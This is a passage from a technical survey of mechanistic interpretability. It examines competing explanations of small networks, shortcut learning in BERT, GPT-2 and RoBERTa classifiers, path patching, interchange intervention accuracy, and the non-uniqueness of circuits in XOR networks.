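Goldstein pointed out that if the first explanation was wrong and the second was right, causal scrubbing had failed as a check, because the first explanation had passed it. Scrubbing can pass false hypotheses, as Scheurer and colleagues showed with their XOR example. But here the test covered only the steps after attention, where the two explanations mostly agree, so the first could be right about the AND and still be wrong about attention.

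Goldstein later wrote that there is no great way to compare the two explanations, or even to know how different they are. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for such comparisons, which scores an explanation by its faithfulness and complexity. Even then, the faithfulness scores need a common starting point. Comparing Goldstein's 98.7% with the 91.5% for the two filters would be unfair because Goldstein used the network's real neuron activations, while the 91.5% comes from predicting the answer from x and y with fixed attention. The 97.4% for boundaries drawn through real activations is a closer comparison.

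An intervention could settle the dispute over attention. For a given pair, an experimenter would take head 2's actual output and subtract its output with averaged attention weights, leaving only the part due to varying attention. The experimenter would then run the network on row 40 with y = 60 (label 0) and replace only that part with the one from y = 70 (label 1). If head 2 carries y, the logit difference should move towards label 1, and the reverse swap should move it towards 0. If the variation is noise, swaps over many rows and columns should not move it in a consistent direction. Heads 0, 1 and 5, which strongly favour x, could serve as controls.

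A second intervention would test whether the cutoffs lie on a common scale, as Goldstein's algorithm requires. Row 30 changes from 0 to 1 at 20.5, and row 40 does so at 64.5. With attention fixed, an experimenter could replace the vector for x with the average of the vectors for these two rows. If the network compares a stored cutoff with a count of y, there should be a single clean change near 42.5. If it has memorised values with no common scale, there is no reason to expect such a change. Swapping one row's vector for the other's would not distinguish the two explanations, because under both it is equivalent to changing x.

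### Explaining the network or recovering the rule

Goldstein's post did not change the official result. Casper found its case compelling and thought two such different explanations of the same process made an interesting case study, but the challenge had already closed. Casper had declared it solved "with an asterisk" because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained the network without producing the program. Casper could have rejected a solution that lacked the program, but thought theirs was illuminating and thorough enough to win.

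Casper concluded more broadly that hand-picked problems may encourage the belief that networks generally perform "program induction", meaning that they work out a compact program from examples. Casper took the number-pair network as a counterexample, since it seemed to label points by interpolating from nearby ones. To the extent that networks in practical use do the same, researchers who look for a hidden program are looking for the wrong thing. Casper therefore expected very limited progress in thoroughly explaining larger networks on tasks that nobody had picked for convenience.

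The result also made Casper less hopeful about "microscope AI", the idea that people could learn about the world by studying trained networks. If a network has memorized examples instead of finding the rule behind them, people may learn nothing about the subject it was trained on, even from an excellent explanation of the network.

A single small network is weak evidence for such broad conclusions, though Casper also cited how hard mechanistic interpretability is in general and theoretical work on how networks learn. Goldstein thought that longer training, or training on all the pairs, might give smoother cutoffs, but did not test this. Casper had argued that relying on toy problems was partly why the field had been relatively unproductive. A reader of Casper's retrospective defended them as easy ways to try immature methods and to isolate one difficulty at a time.

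Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't regard the missing program as a loss for mechanistic interpretability. They wanted to know what the network was doing and had worked out most of it, and they didn't expect the original rule to improve their predictions of the network's behaviour. Casper agreed that it was not a general loss but still counted it as a limitation.

There are good reasons to make the network itself the target. Some details of Casper's program don't affect the labels, so nobody could recover them from any network trained on those labels. For example, replacing the 5.5 with any number from 5 up to but not including 6 would leave every label unchanged. *AlgZoo*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), also defines an explanation in terms of the trained network, as an estimate of the network's loss derived from its mechanism. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a series of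 monthly challenges running in 2026, tells contestants the task (such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence) and asks only for the algorithm that the network has learned.

The rule does help predict the network's answers, contrary to what the solvers expected. It matches the network's answer for 98.6% of pairs, while their two filters, computed from the same inputs, match it for 91.5%. But the rule can't predict which 180 or so pairs the network gets wrong, or how the network's answers change when an experimenter intervenes on its activations.

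## Text classifiers that learn shortcuts

Casper could publish a short program for the number-pair labels, but nobody can write one that decides whether a film review is favourable or a comment is toxic. Classifiers for such tasks therefore usually start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuning continues its training on labelled examples. The networks in this section have more than 100 million parameters, which is small for a language model but far more than the digit classifier has.

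When a task has no known rule, researchers can plant one regularity in the training data and trace its effect through the network. They usually plant a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. For example, if reviews that mention a certain actor happen to be favourable, a network may learn to use the actor's name to predict that a review is favourable.

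### A cue in the data may go unused

A network may not learn every shortcut its training data offers. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *UNMASK* on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019 that read a whole text at once. They fine-tuned both to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" appears in contradictions more often than it should.

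A language model proposed cues of this kind, and statistical tests narrowed them to ten. A second language model then rewrote examples to remove a cue without changing the right answer, and the researchers measured how far the probability of the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six, with the same result for three training seeds. Among the cues the paper singles out, the one most strongly tied to contradiction was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Neither network used it, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten.

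On two sets of film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 cues that could be tested. Most were ordinary sentiment words, but the tests replaced them with wording that preserved each review's meaning, so the network could presumably still detect the sentiment from the replacements.

Editing the input can show that a cue matters, though only approximately. Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each cue. In an audit of 100 rewritten examples, six no longer had the same correct answer. Finding out how a network processes a cue requires intervening inside the network.

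### Path patching

When an experimenter patches the first MLP, all the later layers recompute, so the result does not reveal which route mattered. Path patching changes one component's effect on another while holding other routes fixed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it in the study that found the John-and-Mary circuit. They call the first component the sender and the second the receiver:

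1. Run the network on the original input and on an altered one, and store the activations from both runs.
2. Run it on the original input again, but give the sender its activation from the altered run. Hold every other attention head at its original activation, so that the change cannot travel through them.
3. Record the activation that the receiver would have in this run.
4. Run the network on the original input once more, this time changing only the receiver, to the recorded activation. Everything after it recomputes, and the change in the output is the sender's effect through that receiver.

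The second step still recomputes the MLPs between the sender and the receiver, so a "direct" effect in this procedure can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

A small invented network shows what the method separates. Let x be 1 if a review contains a planted name and 0 if it contains a different one. An early MLP outputs m = 2x, and a late head reads both x and m and outputs

h = 3·max(0, x + m − 1)

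The logit difference is D = x + m + h, which is 9 with the planted name and 0 without it. Starting from the review with the planted name, we can switch one route at a time to the values for the other name:

| What changes | D | Fall in D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| The MLP's output, everywhere | 1 | 8 |
| The MLP's output, only as the head reads it | 3 | 6 |
| The MLP's output, only as it enters D | 7 | 2 |
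| x, only as the head reads it | 6 | 3 |
| x, only as it enters D | 8 | 1 |

Patching the whole MLP lowers D by 8. Path patching divides this into 6 through the head and 2 directly. The effects of the four separate routes add up to 12, more than the total effect of 9, because the head's output depends on x and m together and drops when either changes.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They give each path through the network its own copy of the input, as causal scrubbing does. To test a claim that only certain paths matter, they keep the original input on those paths and put the altered input on all the others:

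proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the claimed paths intact) / (average change with no path intact)

As with the OR and AND networks, keeping a part and removing it are different tests. Suppose the claim is that only the route from the MLP through the head matters in the invented network. With only that route intact, D is 3, a change of 6 out of 9, so the proportion explained is 33%. Cutting the same route in an otherwise intact network removes 67% of the effect.

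Simple explanations can score low on this measure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to a well-known explanation of how a two-layer language model continues a phrase it has seen before. The paths in the simplest version explained 28.2% of the effect, and adding more paths raised this to 48.6%.

### From an actor's name to a label

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts for GPT-2, which reads text from left to right. The names had a known effect on the predicted sentiment, and the researchers could vary them without changing the rest of the review. This kind of shortcut doesn't have to be common; it appeared in 72 of 24,862 reviews, or 0.3% (printed as 0.03% in the paper's text).

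They traced the name's influence along a short path from the name through the first MLP layer, MLP0, to three attention heads near the end of the network: 11.2, 10.10 and 10.6 (layer, then head, counting from 0). These "label heads" push the output towards one class. The path reproduced between 57% and 69% of the shortcut's effect, so a substantial part of the influence travels by other routes.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe the heads as making "premature decisions that bypass contextual analysis". "Premature" seems to refer to the lack of context rather than to an early position in the network, since the heads are in the last two of its twelve layers. Tokens exchange information only through attention, and the path has no attention head between MLP0 and the label heads. The path therefore carries mostly information about the name and little about the sentence around it. A review that calls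 the actor's performance dreadful would send much the same signal as one that praises it.

Switching off heads involved in the shortcut reduced its effect from 30 percentage points to 6. This is stronger evidence than the path alone, because it shows that the network depends on these heads when it is otherwise intact. The four-fifths reduction is larger than the share carried by the path. The two figures measure different things, but it makes sense that the reduction is larger, since switching off a head also removes whatever reached it by other routes.

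The researchers then used the heads to look for shortcuts. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, traces the label heads' decisions back to the tokens responsible, which is possible because a head's output is a weighted average over tokens. By layer 10, however, the vector at each token can contain information from anywhere earlier in the review, so the attribution is no more precise than the timesteps in the speaker network's causal graph.

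The three label heads are also among the eight "backup name mover heads" that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small before any fine-tuning. These heads become more important in the John-and-Mary task when the main name-copying heads are ablated. Heads 10.10 and 10.6 attend to names and copy them much as the main heads do, while 11.2 tends to favour the wrong name. Six of the 24 heads in the last two layers are backup name movers, so three heads picked at random from those layers would all be backup name movers only about 1% of the time. Fine-tuning may have repurposed heads that already handled names. This is only a suggestion, especially as different heads ranked highest in other models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained.

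For comparison, Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched whole layers of GPT-2 without fine-tuning it and measured sentiment with a linear probe on the final layer. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its strongest effects in layers 0 to 3, and these effects varied little with the rest of the sentence. The actor's name also enters its path early, so the network may process a planted name somewhat like an ordinary sentiment word.

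Hatua places the processing of negation, sarcasm and other context in layers 8 to 11, but the evidence for this is less clear. The paper reports that seven kinds of context have their largest effect in layers 0 to 2, but also that the three most important layers for 13 of 15 kinds are 9, 10 and 11, which would leave at most two kinds that could peak early.

### One dominant head or many small effects

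An experimenter who plants a name knows in advance what to look for. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) instead searched whole classifiers for the attention heads that matter. They trained four classifiers by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa to recognise toxic text on each of two datasets. The datasets were Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains statements that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, generated about 13 minority groups. The toxicity in ToxiGen is often subtle.

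Each classifier has 144 attention heads. The researchers set the output of each head to zero in turn and measured the effect on 10,000 test examples, half of them toxic. This is zero ablation, though they call it activation patching. The table lists the head with the largest effect in each classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Head | Rise in loss | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.35% | layer 9, head 5 | 0.132 | 5.03 points |
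| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.88% | layer 6, head 1 | 0.178 | 11.58 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.40% | layer 11, head 2 | 0.020 | 0.55 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 85.98% | layer 4, head 1 | 0.011 | 0.54 points |

Both Jigsaw classifiers have one dominant head, while the ToxiGen classifiers show small effects spread over many layers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that ToxiGen's subtler statements need more distributed processing. But small individual effects can also come from redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, other heads compensated so well that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Ablating the ToxiGen heads in groups would help show whether the task is divided among many heads or whether several heads can each perform it.

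The dominant heads also need to be rechecked, because zero may not be a neutral value for them. In a further experiment, the researchers switched off two heads at a time and varied the share of toxic examples in the test set. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, accuracy fell by 1.67 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.88 points when 90% were. They conclude that the heads selectively detect toxic content.

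Accuracy on a mixed test set is a weighted average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, so these two figures are enough to estimate the effect on each class. Accuracy falls by about 41 points on toxic comments and rises by about 3 on non-toxic ones, because the classifier now answers "non-toxic" far more often. This would happen if the heads detect toxicity, but also if zeroing them only moved the decision threshold, as it did with the anti-1 detectors in the digit classifier. Choosing a new threshold after the ablation could distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy recovered, the heads had mainly supplied an offset, whereas if it stayed low, they had supplied information about the comments.

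RoBERTa shows the reverse pattern on ToxiGen. Switching off its two heads pushes its answers towards "toxic", which Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute to a non-toxic bias in head 1 of layer 6.

### What a two-by-two comparison can separate

How much the effect is concentrated in one head depends more on the dataset than on the choice between BERT and RoBERTa. The largest rise in loss is about 7 times greater on Jigsaw than on ToxiGen for BERT and about 16 times greater for RoBERTa, which makes it less likely that the contrast is peculiar to BERT. Switching between BERT and RoBERTa has no comparable effect, since RoBERTa's top head matters more than BERT's on Jigsaw and less on ToxiGen.

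The design makes it impossible to tell which property of the dataset is responsible. Jigsaw and ToxiGen differ in who wrote the text, how openly toxic it is, and how common toxicity is. Only 7.9% of comments in Jigsaw's natural mixture are toxic, compared with about half of ToxiGen's statements. RoBERTa's accuracies on the natural and balanced Jigsaw sets imply that it catches about 63% of toxic comments and correctly labels 97% of the rest as non-toxic. A classifier that leans so far towards "non-toxic" may be unusually sensitive to the loss of one head that pushes towards "toxic". Fine-tuning on a balanced version of Jigsaw would test whether the imbalance produces the dominant head.

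On comments reworded to mislead the classifiers, the same head had the largest effect in both BERT classifiers, and a different head had the largest effect in both RoBERTa classifiers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this to architecture, but BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same design and differ mainly in pretraining. Both BERT classifiers also started from the same pretrained weights, as did both RoBERTa classifiers, so the recurring heads could equally come from those weights. Testing this would require several versions of BERT pretrained separately from different seeds.

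The researchers also fine-tuned only one classifier for each combination of model and dataset, so they could not measure how much the top head's effect varies between fine-tuning runs. Chance variation seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference that appears in both models, but it could easily explain the smaller differences between BERT and RoBERTa.

### Neurons that predict the label

Linear probes can also be used to choose what to patch. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for the neurons that distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. Without fine-tuning BERT, they collected the CLS token's vector after each of the twelve layers, which gave 9,216 numbers per text, and trained linear probes on these numbers. They repeated this for six text generators, using 3,750 human and 3,750 AI texts for each.

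The first probe, trained with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, selected between 53 and 92 neurons. The second used all 9,216 neurons and served as the classifier, with an accuracy of 90.5% to 98.8%. A probe restricted to the 45 to 62 neurons selected most consistently for each generator still predicted the label with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy.

Blicharz and Grunwald tested whether the selected neurons also control the classifier's answer. They replaced these neurons' values for a human text with those for an AI text of the same kind (both news articles, for example) and counted how often the answer flipped from "human" to "AI". Then they did the reverse. They also patched random sets of neurons of the same size, and replaced the selected neurons' values with their means.

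| Text generator | Flips from human to AI | The same, random neurons | Flips from AI to human | Accuracy lost to mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.65% | 0.03 points |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 2.41% | 0.11 points |
| MPT-30B | 1.52% | 0.14% | 1.36% | 0.05 points |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 1.35% | 0.10 points |
| LLaMA 2 | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.92% | 0.11 points |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 5.74% | 1.06 points |

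Patching the selected neurons flips answers 10 to 16 times as often as patching random ones in the first direction, and 7 to 12 times as often in the second. In one case, replacing 62 values raised the probability of "AI" from 0.7% to 65.4%, but the same round of patches flipped only 47 of 750 texts. Across all the generators, more than nine in ten answers stayed the same, so neurons that predict the label almost perfectly have only a weak effect on the classifier's answer.

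The difference between the two probes can explain much of this gap. If 100 neurons carry identical copies of a signal, the first kind of probe can put all its weight on one of them. The second kind penalizes squared weights, so it spreads the weight evenly and each neuron contributes a hundredth of the score. Any one neuron then predicts the label as well as all 100, but patching it moves the score by just 1% of the difference between the classes. Random neurons are also an easy comparison, because the researchers had selected theirs for being predictive. A stricter comparison would use other neurons with equally large weights in the second probe.

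Blicharz and Grunwald summarise the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase". "Easy to inject" somewhat overstates flip rates of 1% to 8%, and the contrast between injecting and erasing depends partly on the tests. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the mean lies halfway between the two classes, so mean ablation moves the score, on average, only half as far as a patch from the opposite class. Corrected errors also offset new ones when accuracy is measured, while the flip rate counts only changes in one direction.

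They attribute the lower flip rates from AI to human to redundant signals in the neurons they did not patch. But the classifier is linear, so a patch changes its score by

Σ w(i) · [donor(i) − target(i)]

summed over the patched neurons, where w(i) is the probe's weight on neuron i. Exchanging donor and target only reverses the sign. Redundancy limits both directions alike, and the difference between them must come from how the human and AI texts are spread around the threshold.

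The largest limitation is that BERT never ran again after a patch. The experimenters edited stored values and passed them straight to the probe, so changing a neuron in layer 1 left the values from layers 2 to 12 as they were. In a running network, those layers would have recomputed their values. The patches therefore show what the probe uses, but not whether BERT's later layers use the same neurons. In the film-review study, by contrast, the label heads were part of the network that produced the answer. A comparable test for AI-text detection would be to fine-tune BERT as a detector, patch the selected neurons while it is running and let the later layers recompute.

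## Counting every explanation of an XOR network

In a network the size of BERT, researchers can test only a tiny share of the possible explanations. Even Casper's much smaller number-pair classifier has two rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. Their main example computes the XOR of two bits.

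In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle narrow it down to a single value. Méloux and colleagues asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation passing the field's usual tests. In their networks, many explanations usually passed.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

They distinguish two strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then works out what each part computes. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and searches the activations for places that could hold its intermediate values.

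In the first strategy, a perfect circuit is one with a circuit error of zero:

circuit error = (inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree) / (all inputs)

The researchers measure this after deleting everything outside the circuit. Two bits allow only four inputs, so a perfect circuit has to match four answers.

The next step is to interpret the circuit with a mapping, which assigns a logic gate to each neuron and a value of 0 or 1 to each of the neuron's activations. A mapping is consistent if, on every input, each neuron's binary value equals what its gate would compute from the binary values of the neurons before it. This condition resembles the component equivalence that Palumbo and colleagues required of their 2-SAT explanation.

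One neuron can have several such readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both input bits are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above 0.3 count as 1 and those below it as 0, the neuron computes OR, while a cut-off of 0.7 makes it AND. If high activations stand for 0 instead of 1, these become NOR and NAND. Each additional neuron multiplies the number of possible combinations, although consistency rules some of them out.

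### One interchange, worked by hand

The second strategy uses a different score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined. It amounts to activation patching carried out in the algorithm and the network at the same time:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one of its intermediate variables the value it has on the source.
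3. Run the network on the base, but give the neurons that supposedly hold this variable their activations from the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all ordered pairs of inputs on which the algorithm and the network give the same output after matching interventions. At 100%, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that intervening on the algorithm's variable always has the same effect as the matching intervention on the neurons.

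XOR can be written as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). Let P stand for A OR B and R for A AND B, so that the output is P AND NOT R. Here is one interchange of R:

| Run | P | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source: A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, with R from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither input has the answer 1, so the network can't pass this check just because the patch carried over the source's answer. The patch has to change R while leaving P unchanged.

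A network can classify every input correctly and still fail such checks. Geiger and colleagues give the example of an AND network with two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.45·A + 0.05·B

h2 = 0.05·A + 0.5·B

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1, which is right for all four inputs. The proposed explanation is that h1 holds A and h2 holds B. Copying h1 from the source A = 1, B = 0 into the base A = 0, B = 1 gives the algorithm two true bits, so it outputs "true". But the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 interchanges fail, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. One training step on a single failed interchange raised the IIA to 100%.

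Algorithms have far fewer variables than networks have neurons, so comparing them requires simplifying the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, divides this simplification into three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Different choices of what to leave out or merge can produce different abstractions of the same network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) adds another choice by letting a variable correspond to a direction spread over several neurons.

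### What the search found

The XOR network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Keeping or deleting each of its 18 connections gives 2^18 = 262,144 candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings onto the network's neurons.

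These tests rule out most candidates. Only about one in 3,000 possible selections of connections is a perfect circuit. In a second XOR network, with 59 perfect circuits, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and only four aligned with the network. Someone who proposed one of these formulas at random would probably have found out that it was wrong, but if it had aligned, they would have had no reason to look for the other three.

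Wider networks have many more explanations. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 by one count and from 8 to about 3,700 by another. The number of possible circuits grows even faster, rising about a billionfold, because the network goes from 10 connections to 40.

Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons and connections. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small networks trained on Boolean tasks, also found that width increases the number of equivalent circuits and that simpler tasks lead to more redundancy. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

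Networks trained on tasks other than logic gates can also have many valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

### How many explanations conflict

Some of these explanations are compatible with each other. For example, if deleting a connection from a perfect circuit makes no difference, the circuits with and without it count as two explanations.

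A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how much this can inflate a count. It has six components:

- v1 outputs B.
- v2 and v3 both output A.
- v4 and v5 both output A XOR B.
- v6 always outputs 0.

The network combines all six components with XOR, and everything except B cancels out. Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 give the right answer on every input. Eleven of those contain a smaller subset that also works. The other five are v1 alone and four pairs, such as v2 with v4. The four pairs all use the same method, A XOR (A XOR B) = B, with interchangeable copies of each part, so the 16 subsets represent only two ways of computing the answer.

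The same example shows why pruning parts one at a time is not enough. Removing any one part of the circuit made up of v1, v2 and v3 breaks it, so it looks minimal. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which works by itself. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four grades of minimality. The weakest requires only that at least one part be indispensable, and the strongest requires that no smaller circuit work.

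Sorting the 85 circuits in the XOR network in the same way would probably yield far fewer distinct methods. In the follow-up study, networks for simpler tasks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits, which is consistent with this. The 535.8 interpretations per circuit may also overstate the disagreement, because choosing whether to reverse the meaning of 0 and 1 in each of six neurons gives 64 versions of one explanation that differ only in notation.

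The difference between reading a neuron as OR and reading it as AND is more substantial, and an interchange can test it. In the made-up neuron above, the activation is 0.5 when one bit is 1 and 0.9 when both are. If only the OR reading matters to the rest of the network, replacing 0.9 with 0.5 should never change the answer, because both values count as 1. Under the AND reading, the answer could change. Checking consistency can't settle the question because it only compares values from ordinary runs.

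The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss as padding because they are minimal. However, they can't contradict each other about the result of any interchange that both cover, since a mapping with a perfect score predicts the network's output correctly. For example, XOR can also be written as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). Both halves of this formula are 0 when the bits are equal, so swapping either half between (0, 0) and (1, 1) changes nothing. With the first formula, copying R from (0, 0) into (1, 1) changes the output to 1, as does copying P from (1, 1) into (0, 0), so no set of neurons could pass the tests for both formulas.

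If both formulas have perfect scores in one network, they must therefore describe different neurons. Both can be true, just as a company's accounts can be broken down by country or by product. They conflict only if someone claims that one is *the* algorithm the network uses.

### Patching what was left out

Deletion is a lenient test of a circuit. In the two-unit OR network, either h1 or h2 is enough to turn the answer on. With h2 deleted (set to 0), h1 alone gives the right answer on both inputs, and the same is true of h2 with h1 deleted. The network therefore has three perfect circuits: h1, h2, and the two together.

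A stricter test is to patch h2 instead of deleting it. If h2 is given its activation from x = 1 while the input is x = 0, the answer flips, even though h2 is supposed to be irrelevant to the circuit that consists of h1. Each single-unit circuit fails this test and only the pair passes. The stricter test therefore produces a unique explanation, but it consists of the entire hidden layer.

A blog post called *comparing across possible worlds* describes a similar experiment on a small trained XOR network. It treats each candidate set of neurons as one component and everything else as its surroundings, then patches both in both directions:

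| Test | Patch | A good circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | clean circuit into corrupted run | the clean answer returns |
| Necessity | corrupted circuit into clean run | the clean answer disappears |
| Completeness | clean surroundings into corrupted run | the clean answer does not return |
| Independence | corrupted surroundings into clean run | the clean answer remains |

Several sets of neurons scored perfectly on sufficiency, and several did on necessity. One set scored higher than all the others on completeness and independence. This is some evidence that many circuits judged by deletion alone would fail these two further tests. But there are several versions of that set, with the same neurons and different connections, and they all tied. The experiment also covers only one network and its four inputs.

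Hadad and colleagues go further by requiring a proof. They call a circuit "patching-robust" if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output when the left-out parts are set to any values they can take as the network's input varies over a continuous region. To check this, they join the network to a copy of the circuit and use verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs. In their experiments on image classifiers, extremely small perturbations broke circuits that earlier methods had checked only on sampled inputs. The proof makes a circuit more trustworthy, but other circuits may also qualify.

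### When the translation does the work

IIA can also become too easy to pass. The XOR search required each variable to correspond to particular neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the translation between neurons and variables be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network can then be matched perfectly to every algorithm for its task.

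One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible translation can then map each activation back to its input and compute the algorithm's variable from that input, whether or not the network ever computed it. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random, untrained weights, where their translations reached an IIA of 100% on the John-and-Mary task.

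IIA can still be useful. The problem does not arise in this form with linear translations, and simpler translations were enough for a perfect score as training progressed. But a high IIA means little unless the translation is limited, and researchers have no agreed principle for setting the limit. A strict limit could also miss a real mechanism, because some networks do seem to store information non-linearly.

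### Does this happen in larger networks?

It is possible to test every subset of a small group of neurons in a language model, though nobody can list every circuit in the whole model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. The questions required two steps, such as naming the villain opposed by the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. When Yavuz patched in the group's activations from the simpler question of who the main character is, the model often preferred "Simba", but patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

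Flipping the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped it had between four and eight neurons, depending on the model. Across three models, the whole group flipped the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of them two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone. A researcher who found only one of these subsets would have found a real causal effect but would have no grounds for calling that subset the model's mechanism.

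Such alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory, having chosen the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. The difference may arise simply because a less confident answer takes a smaller change to flip, and so fewer neurons.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two whole circuits that both achieve perfect accuracy on the John-and-Mary task but share only 4.1% of the parts that appear in either. Researchers dispute how far such circuits are competing explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different parts may carry out the same mechanism.

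### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In their conference talk slides, Méloux and colleagues present a choice between changing the criteria and changing the expectation that there is one explanation.

The second option is pragmatic. If an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that other explanations would also work. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) offers a principled version of this view. Biologists and neuroscientists use several overlapping descriptions of one mechanism, each for a different purpose, and the paper questions whether neural networks have one true decomposition either.

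But a circuit with zero error may still not be enough to predict and control the network's behavior. In the OR network, the circuit with only h1 predicts every answer correctly, yet deleting h1 would not switch off the "on" answer, because h2 would keep it on. A pragmatist who wanted to switch off that answer would have to reject this circuit, even though it passes the usual test. Many of the 85 XOR circuits might fail in the same way.

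Whether an explanation is unique matters more when someone has to rely on a particular claim, such as that a certain component causes a classifier's decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the finding of Méloux and colleagues and measures the problems that non-uniqueness causes when an explanation is formally filed as evidence. The paper also acknowledges a serious objection to its design. If the method for finding circuits picks one of many that behave identically, a claim that changes between analyses may show only which circuit the method happened to pick.

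For stricter criteria, Méloux and colleagues point to inner interpretability, a framework that validates an explanation against several kinds of evidence instead of a single score. Combining tests should help, because the OR and AND readings of a neuron can both be consistent yet imply different results for an interchange. But the tied connections in the patched XOR network suggest that some ambiguity would remain.

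In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them ask whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either works. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the variants' activations are about as similar to the other network's as to those of the network they came from.

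They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. With 100 networks per algorithm, the method could distinguish all six. Its similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore reflected how much the algorithms differ, which a count of explanations does not.

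The method still depends on knowing which components can be altered safely. Sun and Toneva identified these components using circuits published by other researchers when they compared trained language models on the John-and-Mary task. If many circuits in a network pass the usual tests, the set of irrelevant components depends on which circuit is used, so the choice of variants could reintroduce the original ambiguity.

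## Networks trained to add modulo a prime

XOR is addition modulo 2, which means adding the two bits and keeping the remainder after division by 2. Replacing 2 with a larger prime p gives a task with p classes. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and the correct output is the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1, so the correct class is 1.

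Small networks learn to add modulo a prime perfectly, but researchers have explained how they do it in several ways. This is partly because retraining changes what a network learns and partly because two explanations can fit much of the same evidence.

### A score built from cosines

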